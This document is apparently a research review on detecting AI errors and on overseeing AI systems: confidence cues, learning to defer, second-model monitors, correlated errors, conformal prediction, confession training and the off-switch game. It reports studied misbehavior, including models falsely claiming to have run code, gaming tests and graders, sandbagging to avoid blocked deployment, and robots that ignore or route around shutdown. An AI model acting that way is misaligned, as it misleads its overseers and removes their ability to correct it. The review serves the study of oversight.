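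The display can mislead users, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge. They say their aim is to show that designers should take people's reactions into account, not to propose a method for practical use. The gain might also not last, since confident failures lowered trust for many rounds in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game. Exaggeration can do harm even in a short experiment, since Li and colleagues found that overconfident advice improved people's accuracy less than honest advice did.

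Designers can correct for underused advice without misstating the AI's confidence, by changing when a cue appears or telling users how their own accuracy compares. Ma and colleagues, whose system estimates the user's chance of being right as well as the AI's, tried three such approaches. One displayed both estimates. Another showed the recommendation immediately when the AI was more likely to be right, and had users decide for themselves first when the user was more likely to be right. The third varied whether the system gave a recommendation. All three helped most when the AI was wrong. The second approach still exploits people's tendency to stick with the first answer they see, but does so without giving them false information.

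### Learning to defer

Learning to defer replaces the warning with a decision about who should handle each case. Developers train a separate model, the rejector, on past cases with the right answer, the AI's answer and a person's answer. The rejector learns to send a case to the person when doing so has the lower expected loss. Unlike failure prediction, it should leave a case with the AI when both the AI and the person are likely to be wrong, because deferring would only take up the person's time.

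Researchers have mostly tested learning to defer on simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) instead used recorded readings of 324 chest X-rays by radiologists working with and without an AI's help. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with the AI on 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone. When the rejector could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's advice, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist.

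The best rejector did equally well when given only the name of the finding, such as an enlarged heart. It had in effect learned which arrangement suited each kind of finding rather than which images were difficult. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists into one average reader, because each had read too few of the same images. No radiologist worked with the system, so the result shows what such routing could achieve on past data.

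*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists changes in expert behavior as one of the conditions its analysis does not cover. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found such changes when it followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted almost all. A rejector or cue trigger fitted to the average radiologist in the first year would have suited few of them by the second.

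### Tests with doctors and dentists

A warning about an AI error can be useful to one user and not to another. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 radiology residents chose how to manage invented breast imaging cases, with AI risk estimates that either fitted the case or conflicted with it. Advanced residents were right 90.7% of the time with fitting estimates and 89.3% with conflicting ones. The study's overall figures imply that early-stage residents' accuracy fell from about 77% to 45%. A cue on the conflicting estimates would have been very useful to the early-stage residents but of almost no use to the advanced ones.

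*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* suggests how much a cue against over-trust could add. The AI led residents to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, for a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. A perfect warning about the AI's errors could have prevented only the mistakes in that 1.5%, unless it also led residents to rethink diagnoses that both they and the AI had got wrong.

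Seeing an AI's answer also changes how confident people are. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, AI support made dental students and dentists more confident in both right and wrong assessments of early tooth decay. For students and general dentists, confidence became a weaker indicator of whether they were right, while for dental radiologists it remained a clearer one. Software that uses a person's confidence to align its own, or to estimate P_man, should therefore ask for it before showing the AI's answer.

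### What an evaluation should report

ECE and AUROC compare a signal with the AI's errors but do not measure whether users notice those errors. An evaluation of a cue trigger should also report how many of the AI's errors users miss without cues, and what share of those missed errors the trigger flags at its intended threshold. Users should see the AI's answers during this test, because people who can solve a case alone may still miss the AI's error, as the residents who abandoned correct diagnoses did. Separate figures for beginners and experts would show who benefits.

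The evaluation should also state how heavily it weights errors, checking and false cues, and report the net benefit for a range of weights. Medical researchers do something similar with decision curve analysis, which plots a model's net benefit against the threshold at which a doctor would act.

These figures describe the value a trigger could have. To measure the value people get from it, evaluators need a randomized comparison of users with and without cues. They should count the errors users catch because of a cue, the correct outputs users abandon because of one, the time users spend checking, and the unflagged errors each group catches.

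## Checks that do not rely on the system's own estimate

Part of a reliability estimate can come from outside the AI. Designers can count how often the AI succeeded at similar tasks, measure the conditions it works in, run a second model alongside it, or have people check a sample of its outputs. Each check needs data that a confidence score doesn't, and each still misses some failures in which the AI was confident.

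### Track records by type of task

A track record is the AI's past success rate on one type of task. If an AI has read 180 of 200 handwritten forms correctly, the software uses 90% as P_auto for the next one. An overconfident model can't inflate this figure, because it comes from outcomes. But someone has to check those outcomes, and any error they miss counts as a success. A new version of the model also needs a new record.

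A track record gives every task of the same type the same estimate, so it can't separate right outputs from wrong ones within a type. A user who would succeed 80% of the time would never see a cue on a handwritten form, and every error the AI made on one would be a confident failure. Narrower types help, but each has fewer past cases. A 90% success rate has a margin of error of about four points when measured on 200 cases, but about 13 points when those cases are split into ten subtypes of 20 each.

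Knowing the type of task may also reveal little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested whether software could predict from a question which of 15 language models would answer it correctly. Always using the best model gave 90.1% accuracy. Choosing models with a predictor that used the question's wording and subject gave 90.6%, and two more powerful predictors scored below 90.1%. However, the 15 language models had similar strengths. A person and an AI may differ more, and in Sun and colleagues' X-ray study the name of the finding was enough to choose between them.

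### Measured conditions and separate sensors

Designers can also track an AI's reliability separately for each condition. In Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment, the drone's reliability depended only on the weather, so a weather report and a log of past inspections would have been enough to decide when to show the cues. This only helps if the condition affects the AI. In Dario and colleagues' runway tests, for example, the aircraft's position was almost useless as a warning sign.

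A separate sensor can reveal a failure when the cause doesn't affect that sensor. Glare can blind a camera but not a radar. If the radar registers a vehicle where the camera-based system reports an empty road, a warning is justified, however confident the system is. An OOD detector that analyzes the camera's image doesn't have this advantage, because it uses the same degraded picture. The extra sensor costs money, and its false detections would cause false cues. It also wouldn't help with a new subtype in a clear photograph, because the sensors work well there and the classifier misinterprets what they record.

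### A second model that watches the first

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) presents KGFP, a monitor that predicts whether the object-detection network YOLOv8 has missed anyone in an image. When such a network overlooks a pedestrian, it produces no output for that person, so there is no low confidence score to trigger a warning.

KGFP combines the features that YOLOv8 computes internally with those that DINO, a general-purpose image network, computes from the same photograph. It converts each set of features into a direction defined by 64 numbers. Zimmermann and colleagues trained KGFP on about 58,000 labeled photographs so that the angle between the two directions would be small when YOLOv8 had found every person and large when it had missed one. KGFP rejects an image if the angle is too large. Two random directions in 64 dimensions are nearly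 always close to perpendicular, so KGFP should by default reject an image if neither network computes meaningful features from it.

The researchers set the threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The unfamiliar images were cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and scenes in bad weather:

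| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 29.1% |
| Best of three OOD methods | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| Classifier using DINO's features alone | 69.1% | 30.0% |
| KGFP | 84.5% | 34.2% |

On familiar photographs, KGFP cut the share of people missed without a warning from 36% to about 16%. On unfamiliar images it barely helped, and YOLOv8 still missed two thirds of the people in the images KGFP accepted. Zimmermann and colleagues write in their conclusion that KGFP reaches 85% on both kinds of image, but their results contradict this.

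KGFP is only partly an outside check. DINO's features alone helped little, so most of the improvement required YOLOv8's internal features as well. The study doesn't isolate how much DINO adds, because the OOD methods that used only YOLOv8's features were not trained on labeled failures. Both networks receive the same photograph, so neither can detect a person completely hidden by darkness.

A second language model can check the first in a similar way. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model read another's answer and measured how low a probability it assigned to the words. In their example, a Llama model wrongly answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model assigns "1942" a low probability. For a one-token answer, the score is 1 divided by that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives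 a score of 2 and a probability of 0.01 gives a score of 100. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score detected errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

The method fails when the second model has the same gaps in its knowledge. For one pair of models with almost equal accuracy on trivia questions, the AUROC fell to 0.42, which is worse than chance, while the first model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. But the two signals can complement each other. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the answers a model repeated most consistently, other models disagreed more with the wrong ones.

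### Random audits by people

Confident failures never trigger a cue, so reviewers can estimate how common they are by checking a random sample of unflagged outputs. Suppose they check 300 and find no errors. If 1% of all unflagged outputs were wrong, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make this even less likely, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

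After n checks without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that medical researchers use this rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. To lower the limit to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check 3,000 outputs without finding an error. If they found one error among 300, the limit would rise from about 1% to about 1.6%.

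The limit applies only to the group as a whole. Among 100,000 unflagged outputs, nearly 1,000 could still be wrong, and the audit would not help a user recognize one. The audit can also miss a rare type of task on which the AI always fails. If photographs taken at night make up 0.5% of the unflagged outputs, there is a 22% chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works within subgroups, but each subgroup needs its own sample.

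An audit also counts only the errors that reviewers recognize. If they recognize 70% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 answers puts the upper bound on the true error rate at about 1.4% instead of 1%. In the CRiDiT chatbot study, observers failed to mark mistakes that participants had noticed. Where people cannot check the answers at all, an audit that finds no errors is very little evidence that the answers are correct.

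### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that has a guaranteed chance of including the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure for a classifier:

1. Collect held-out cases with known answers, for example 99 of them.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the right answer. A high score means that the classifier was badly wrong.
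3. For a 90% guarantee, sort the scores and take the 90th lowest, because 90% of 99 + 1 is 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new case, include every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the classifier gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for fox and 0.10 for dog, the set contains cat and fox. A warning system could show a cue whenever the set has more than one answer.

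If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set includes the right answer. This guarantee holds even if the classifier's probabilities are badly calibrated.

However, the guarantee is an average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of two groups, A with 90% of the population and B with 10%. If the sets always include the right answer for group A and never for group B, the guarantee still holds. The guarantee also doesn't mean that sets with only one answer are right 90% of the time. Suppose 500 of 1,000 cases get a single answer, and the right answer is missing from 80 of these sets and 20 of the others. Coverage is 90% overall, but the single answers are right only 84% of the time, and users would get no cue about the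 80 errors.

Designers can set a separate threshold for each group they know about, just as they can keep a separate track record for each. Each group then needs enough held-out cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) warns that prediction sets with a guarantee for every category become very large unless each category has many observations.

The method also relies on the AI's own estimate, since the sets depend on the classifier's probabilities. With random scores, the guarantee would still hold, but the sets would be useless. *CLEAR* (2025) similarly notes that a method can have perfect average coverage while ranking its uncertainties arbitrarily.

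Coverage can also fall sharply when future cases differ from past ones, even if only the software's settings change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions with a coverage target of 90%. When they set the threshold under the same settings as in use, average coverage was 90.2%. When they set it under a different temperature or numerical precision, with the same models and kind of questions, average coverage fell to 63.9%, and to 50.8% in the worst case. A lower temperature pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1, so a right answer that was only the model's second choice can fall below the old threshold.

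### When different models make the same mistakes

The obvious objection to a second model is that it may have the same blind spots as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the problem in a formula. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of a set of false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

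p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an AI accepts 50 of 1,000 false claims and a somewhat weaker checker accepts 100:

| Correlation of errors | AI errors that the checker also makes | AI errors that the checker exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 |
| 0.3 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 38 | 12 |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 | 0 |

The checker's accuracy is the same in every row, but a correlation of 0.3 between its errors and the system's already leaves five times as many errors undetected as there would be if the two were independent.

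Gorbett and colleagues measured such correlations among 15 openly available models by training classifiers on the models' activations to judge whether claims were true. With one type of classifier, the average correlation was 0.28, and disagreement exposed only 43% of the more accurate model's errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap comes from p₁p₂, the product of the two models' error rates, so a more accurate checker may help more than one from a different company.

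Other recent studies find that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

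Adding more checkers therefore brings little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Agreement was still somewhat informative, because the majority was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed. Some of these errors are debatable, since the right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

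Even correlations between pairs of models can understate how often many models fail together. Chen found that 67 models, including the leading ones of June 2026, all failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about twice the share that their pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but no vote among these models could have produced the right answer to any of them.

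People seem to share fewer errors with each other than language models do. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three language models had an average correlation of 0.77, while those of human forecasters usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. This is a reason to use human audits where people can judge the answers. A radar or visibility gauge shares no training data with the AI, so the evidence on shared model errors doesn't apply to it, although heavy rain might affect both radar and camera.

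Checking for logical consistency can reveal some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims in which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But if two models both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent, so this check does not detect the error.

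### Combining outside data with the system's own signals

Outside data can establish how often an AI succeeds at a type of task or under given conditions, and how much its own warning signs are worth. Suppose a track record shows that the AI gets 90% of a certain type of task right. Reviewers have also found that its confidence is low on 60% of its wrong outputs and 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 tasks, low confidence then marks 60 wrong outputs and 90 right ones:

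| AI's confidence | Outputs | Right | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 150 | 90 | 60% |
| High | 850 | 810 | 95% |

A user who would succeed 80% of the time should get a cue when the AI's confidence is low. Every rate in this calculation comes from the track record and the audit, and the AI's confidence signal only determines which row each output falls in. Without that signal, all 1,000 tasks would have an estimate of 90%, and the user would never get a cue. Even with the signal, the user gets no cue for the 40 failures where the AI's confidence is high.

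Sensors and second models can also help sort individual cases, but they don't replace information about what happens inside the AI. A coding agent may have skipped a test, or a search agent may have guessed because it found no source, and the final answer may not show this. Outsiders with access to the AI's activations and the record of its work can look for signs of such problems without relying on its stated confidence, as KGFP does with YOLOv8's features. Users of a commercial model usually lack that access, so they have to rely on the model's own reports for this information.

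## Honest self-reporting of unreliability and the oversight of more capable systems

Self-flagging means that an AI system reports that its own output or action may be unreliable. For example, a coding agent might note when it hands over its work that one test still fails, or that it guessed a file's format. When a system omits a flag it should have raised, the user can't tell why from the omission alone, but the remedy depends on the cause.

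### Not knowing and not saying

A due flag can be missing for three reasons:

- The system has no sign of the error. An agent that misreads a request may write code that does the wrong thing, then write tests based on the same misreading. Every test passes.
- The system has a sign that its report does not use. Miao and Ungar found information about accuracy in language models' activations, but the confidence percentages that the models stated depended on something else.
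- The system has a sign and reports otherwise. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives the example of a model that had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. Its reasoning noted that the counts might not be exact, yet it labeled the sentences with the required numbers.

To tell these apart, researchers can first look elsewhere in the system for information about the error by training a probe on its activations, sampling more answers or rephrasing the question. If none of these methods distinguishes the wrong output from correct ones, the system probably had no information about the error, although a better probe might still find some.

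If overseers find a sign of an unreported problem, such as a failed test, they can point the system to it. If the system then flags the problem, this suggests that it had missed the sign earlier. Overseers can also keep the evidence the same and change whether admitting a problem lowers the system's reward. If the system flags problems only when doing so doesn't lower its reward, the incentive is leading it to leave out problems it can identify, whether or not it intends to deceive.

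*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a model that claimed to have run code it had not run, and repeated the claim when the user asked about it. When the researchers questioned the same model through a separate role trained to describe its behavior, it correctly identified the claim as false. The model therefore had access to the truth, but this evidence doesn't show whether its original answers ignored the truth or contradicted it.

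### The argument for self-flagging

The case for relying on self-flagging as AI improves has four premises:

1. People can check only part of what an AI system produces.
2. As systems become more skilled than their overseers, people notice fewer errors unaided.
3. A system holds information about its own reliability that overseers cannot get in other ways.
4. Training can make the system report that information.

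If all four hold, honest self-flagging lets people oversee work they could not fully check themselves. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

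### What overseers can check

Even today's agents are hard to check. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only agents' outputs does not reliably catch their errors, and that thoroughly testing their many possible action sequences is too expensive for most organizations that use agents.

The second premise depends more on the task. A test suite or a proof checker can verify work that no reviewer could have produced, so reviewers can catch some errors even when the AI is more skilled than they are. No such check exists for judging what a set of experiments implies about an AI's safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks like this, human approval does not indicate correctness, and an AI could make systematic errors that nobody detects.

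Suppose an AI produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them wrong, and reviewers have time to check 500. If they recognize 80% of the errors they look at, they will find about 8 by checking outputs at random. If the AI flags 120 of the wrong outputs and 380 of the right ones, they will find 96 by checking the flagged outputs. But if the work is so difficult that they recognize only 20% of errors, they will find only 24 with the same flags. When people can no longer judge the work, a flag has to point to something they can verify, such as a skipped test.

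### What a system can report about itself

Evidence from current agents gives the third premise limited support. On difficult coding tasks, agents predicted their own success barely better than chance, and some models' difficulty estimates predicted other models' results about as well as their own results.

But an agent that cannot judge whether its code works may still have information about how it produced the code. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* tested whether a model can report on its own behavior better than outsiders can. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model. The observer uses the same weights as the assistant role, which answers users, and has access to the same internal computation.

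They trained it on two kinds of question. In one, the observer predicted what the assistant would do with a request. In the other, it saw an answer that the assistant had written under a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and had to work out the trait. They then tested whether it could detect several kinds of misbehavior. These included shifting an ethical judgment toward the user's view, gaming a coding test and claiming to have run code. These are the average AUROCs over five tests:

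| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |
| A decoder that answers questions from the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
| An outside model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
| General honesty training for the assistant | 0.864 |
| The observer's training, given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Separate observer | 0.907 |

Two larger outside models that received the observer's training data scored 0.684 and 0.647. The researchers take this as evidence that access to the assistant's own computation helps. But both models scored lower than the outside model without this training, so the data may have been poorly suited to other models. The gap between the observer's 0.907 and the 0.828 of the outside model without this training is a fairer estimate of the advantage. That gap nearly disappeared when the methods reasoned before answering and stated a probability,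 with 0.823 for the observer and 0.822 for the outside model.

The study covers one model and mostly concerns misbehavior, so it does not show that a model can recognize its ordinary mistakes. The researchers also acknowledge that the observer may have learned to predict the assistant's behavior without reading its internal states. The third premise is therefore more plausible when applied to what a system did than to whether its answer is right.

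### Training models to confess

OpenAI's "confessions" are the best-known attempt to establish the fourth premise. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a report that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate model scores this report only for honesty. The score does not affect the reward for the answer, so admitting a shortcut does not lower that reward.

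OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. That share would be 11% if the model broke them in 40% of cases and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

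Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not detect its mistake. The method worked mainly when the model had some sign of the problem.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty could be the easiest way for a model to earn the reward for its confession. Suppose a real solution to a hard coding task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Training on the answer then favors the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the grader half the time. But a model that admits the trick can show how it worked, and if the grader accepts this evidence more than half the time, honesty earns more.

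An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this. The grader was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it with false labels like those in the letter. During the same training, the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the same grader scored them, until it admitted nearly all its violations. The task suits the method well, since anyone can count the words in a sentence once a confession points to it.

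The effects of training also varied. In a later comparison by Barak and colleagues, trained models were more likely to state that misbehavior had broken an instruction than to say they were unsure whether it had occurred. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid scoring above 50%, which would have prevented its deployment.

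### Grading reports when nobody knows the truth

A developer can reward accurate reports only if it can tell which reports are accurate. When training the observer, the researchers compared its answers with the assistant's actual behavior. Developers can't make such a comparison on tasks where people can't establish the truth, and a model trained on checkable cases may behave differently on those tasks.

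OpenAI replies that the grader needs no answer key because it judges whether the confession is complete and supported by evidence, and a true account is usually easier to support than an invented one. This also lets developers include confessions in ordinary training instead of only in special safety tests.

That reply is strongest for admissions. A grader can verify "I changed the test so that it would pass" by looking at the test. But to verify "I found no problems", it has to check the whole answer, which was too difficult in the first place. If the grader accepted 95% of false assurances and 90% of honest admissions, training would favor the false assurances. A system that can predict which errors the grader will overlook could therefore learn to admit only the errors it expects the grader to catch.

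Confessions also depend on the questions that developers think to ask. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer those questions honestly and still leave out a problem nobody had anticipated. They see the model's written reasoning as a complementary source because it does not follow a fixed structure.

Using self-reports to improve the system could also teach it to behave in ways the reports miss, so *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports.

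### Admissions that vary between training runs

Even without any pressure to hide mistakes, further training can change how often a model admits them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained small models to combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. Most of the models had already learned from examples to admit failed attempts. The reward then depended only on solving the task. The researchers repeated the same training many times, changing only random details such as the order of the problems:

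| Model | Training runs | Tasks solved | Failures admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, told in the prompt to report failures | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

How often a model admits its failures affects how far its other answers can be trusted. Suppose a model solves 42 of 100 tasks and never reports failure on a task it solved. If it admits 90% of its 58 failures, it gives about 48 answers without an admission, and 88% of them are right. If it admits only 26%, it gives about 85 such answers, and 49% are right. Comparing the two versions by tasks solved would not show this difference, because both solve 42.

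Very small changes were enough to cause this variation. When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which altered the rounding, the model admitted anywhere from 19% to 85% of its failures. Its use of a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as much when nothing in the training determined when to use it. When a marker in the prompt determined its use, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly by the end of training. This suggests that admissions were unstable because the reward did not determine when to make them, rather than because they were admissions of failure.

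The researchers also could not tell whether a model that did not admit an error had recognized it. The models nearly always reached a point where an admission could begin, but many then ended their answers. Inserting the paragraph break that had preceded admissions in the training examples made admissions more frequent, so some of them depended on a formatting habit. Adding a message that the answer was wrong did not make admissions any more consistent.

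Penalizing the model for moving away from its original behavior on failed attempts reduced the variation in its admission rate. In 19 pairs of runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of that rate fell from 28 percentage points to 9. The share of failures that the model falsely claimed as successes fell from 27% to 14%. The penalty made the 1.5-billion-parameter model somewhat worse at its tasks.

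Developers could also reward admissions directly, but this can only reinforce admissions that the model still sometimes makes. The tasks were artificial, and smaller tests with two other model families did not find as large a spread. Still, the results are a reason to measure the confession rate again after each round of training, because it may change from one version to the next.

### Reports without evidence

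de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, tested what a reader can learn from a self-report alone. They propose a protocol for deciding whether an AI agent has earned its payment, and the test supports their case for it. Nine language models judged invented reports of completed work. These included 30 matched twins, a sound case and a defective one with the same task, described fix and wording. No judge approved the sound work more often than the defective work.

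The texts for good and bad work were identical, so this result was inevitable, apart from chance. The test does not measure how often real agents describe good and bad work in the same words, but it shows that a judge can look careful without being able to tell good work from bad. Four judges approved none of the defective work with only a bare report, but they approved at most half of the legitimate work. Mistral Large approved 87% of the defective work with only a bare report, and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 97%. When a signed log named the failing tests, every judge caught the defect.

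A system's report on its own work is informative only to the extent that it differs between good and bad work. Training can create this difference, and readers can check the report against a log or test result. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose ignoring any verdict that rests only on a self-report when the stakes are high. That is sensible for assurances, but an admission of failure deserves attention even without proof, because a system rewarded for good work has little reason to invent one.

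### Shared blind spots and excessive flags

A system may fail to flag the same errors it fails to avoid in its answers. OpenAI's finding that most unconfessed violations came from confusion supports this objection, and the problem could grow as systems improve. A system that recognizes a mistake can often correct it before submitting its work, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be ones it does not recognize.

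Incomplete flags can still be useful. In the example with 10,000 outputs, they raised the number of errors found from 8 to 96. But reviewers who checked only flagged outputs would miss the 80 errors the AI left unflagged. To find any of them, reviewers would have to reserve some time for random audits or use a second model, and stay alert when no flag appears.

A cautious system might instead flag everything. If the AI flagged 5,000 outputs, including all 200 wrong ones, reviewers with time for 500 would look at only 20 of the errors and recognize 16. If it flagged all 10,000, they would recognize 8, the same as without flags. A developer can discourage this by penalizing false flags as well as missed ones, or by rewarding calibrated confidence, as Damani and colleagues did. Reviewers can then start with the outputs most likely to be wrong. This works only if the confidence scores rank errors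 well, which again depends on the third premise.

### What developers ask of their models

The largest developers already ask their models for self-reports of this kind. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) announced a revision of the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Honesty and transparency are among its five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models similarly asks them to be calibrated and open about their confidence, and honest about their mistakes and about what they did and did not do.

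These documents state goals. The Chinese news report *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, current models do not yet fully meet the new Spec. Even a model that met it could leave errors unflagged, because reporting uncertainty truthfully does not help when the model is certain of a wrong answer.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when an AI system would let a person stop it. In the model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. Its uncertainty is about what the human values, whereas a reliability estimate is about success at a task. In both cases, though, the system's confidence determines whether it asks for help.

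The robot is considering an action with value U to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E is the average according to the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of value U. The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative.

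Suppose the action is worth 10 if it is good and −20 if it is bad. These are the expected values for two levels of confidence, with a human who never makes mistakes and one who makes the wrong choice 10% of the time:

| Robot's belief that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, human never wrong | Waiting, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

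If the human is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than acting, because the human stops only bad actions. The advantage of waiting shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. If the human can make mistakes, a robot that is 99% sure its action is good will calculate that it does better by bypassing the human. If the true chance that the action is good is 80%, bypassing the human lowers the expected value from 6.8 to 4.0.

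An AI system can be right to ignore a person when its confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, so designers should represent an agent's uncertainty accurately. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human has limited rationality, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

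### Carey's reply

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a human values from the human's behavior. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that a robot that is uncertain about some things may still ignore a shutdown command if it is wrong about others.

In Carey's example, a robot's plan is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The plan is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, and the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It is still uncertain about θ, but it now values the plan at either 2 or 54. Both are better than the 0 it would get for shutting down, so no order from the human can change its decision.

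In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and θ is 1. Each of these cases loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. The theorem about rational humans does not apply, because it assumes that the robot's beliefs follow correctly from the evidence.

A robot that always obeys a shutdown order, regardless of what it calculates, solves the problem in this version. The human can then earn 0.9 on average, getting 1 when the robot works correctly and 0 when it has the error. But the faulty robot avoids the point where the human could stop it if it can take another route. A large reward for shutting down doesn't help either, because robots without the error then also shut down and achieve nothing.

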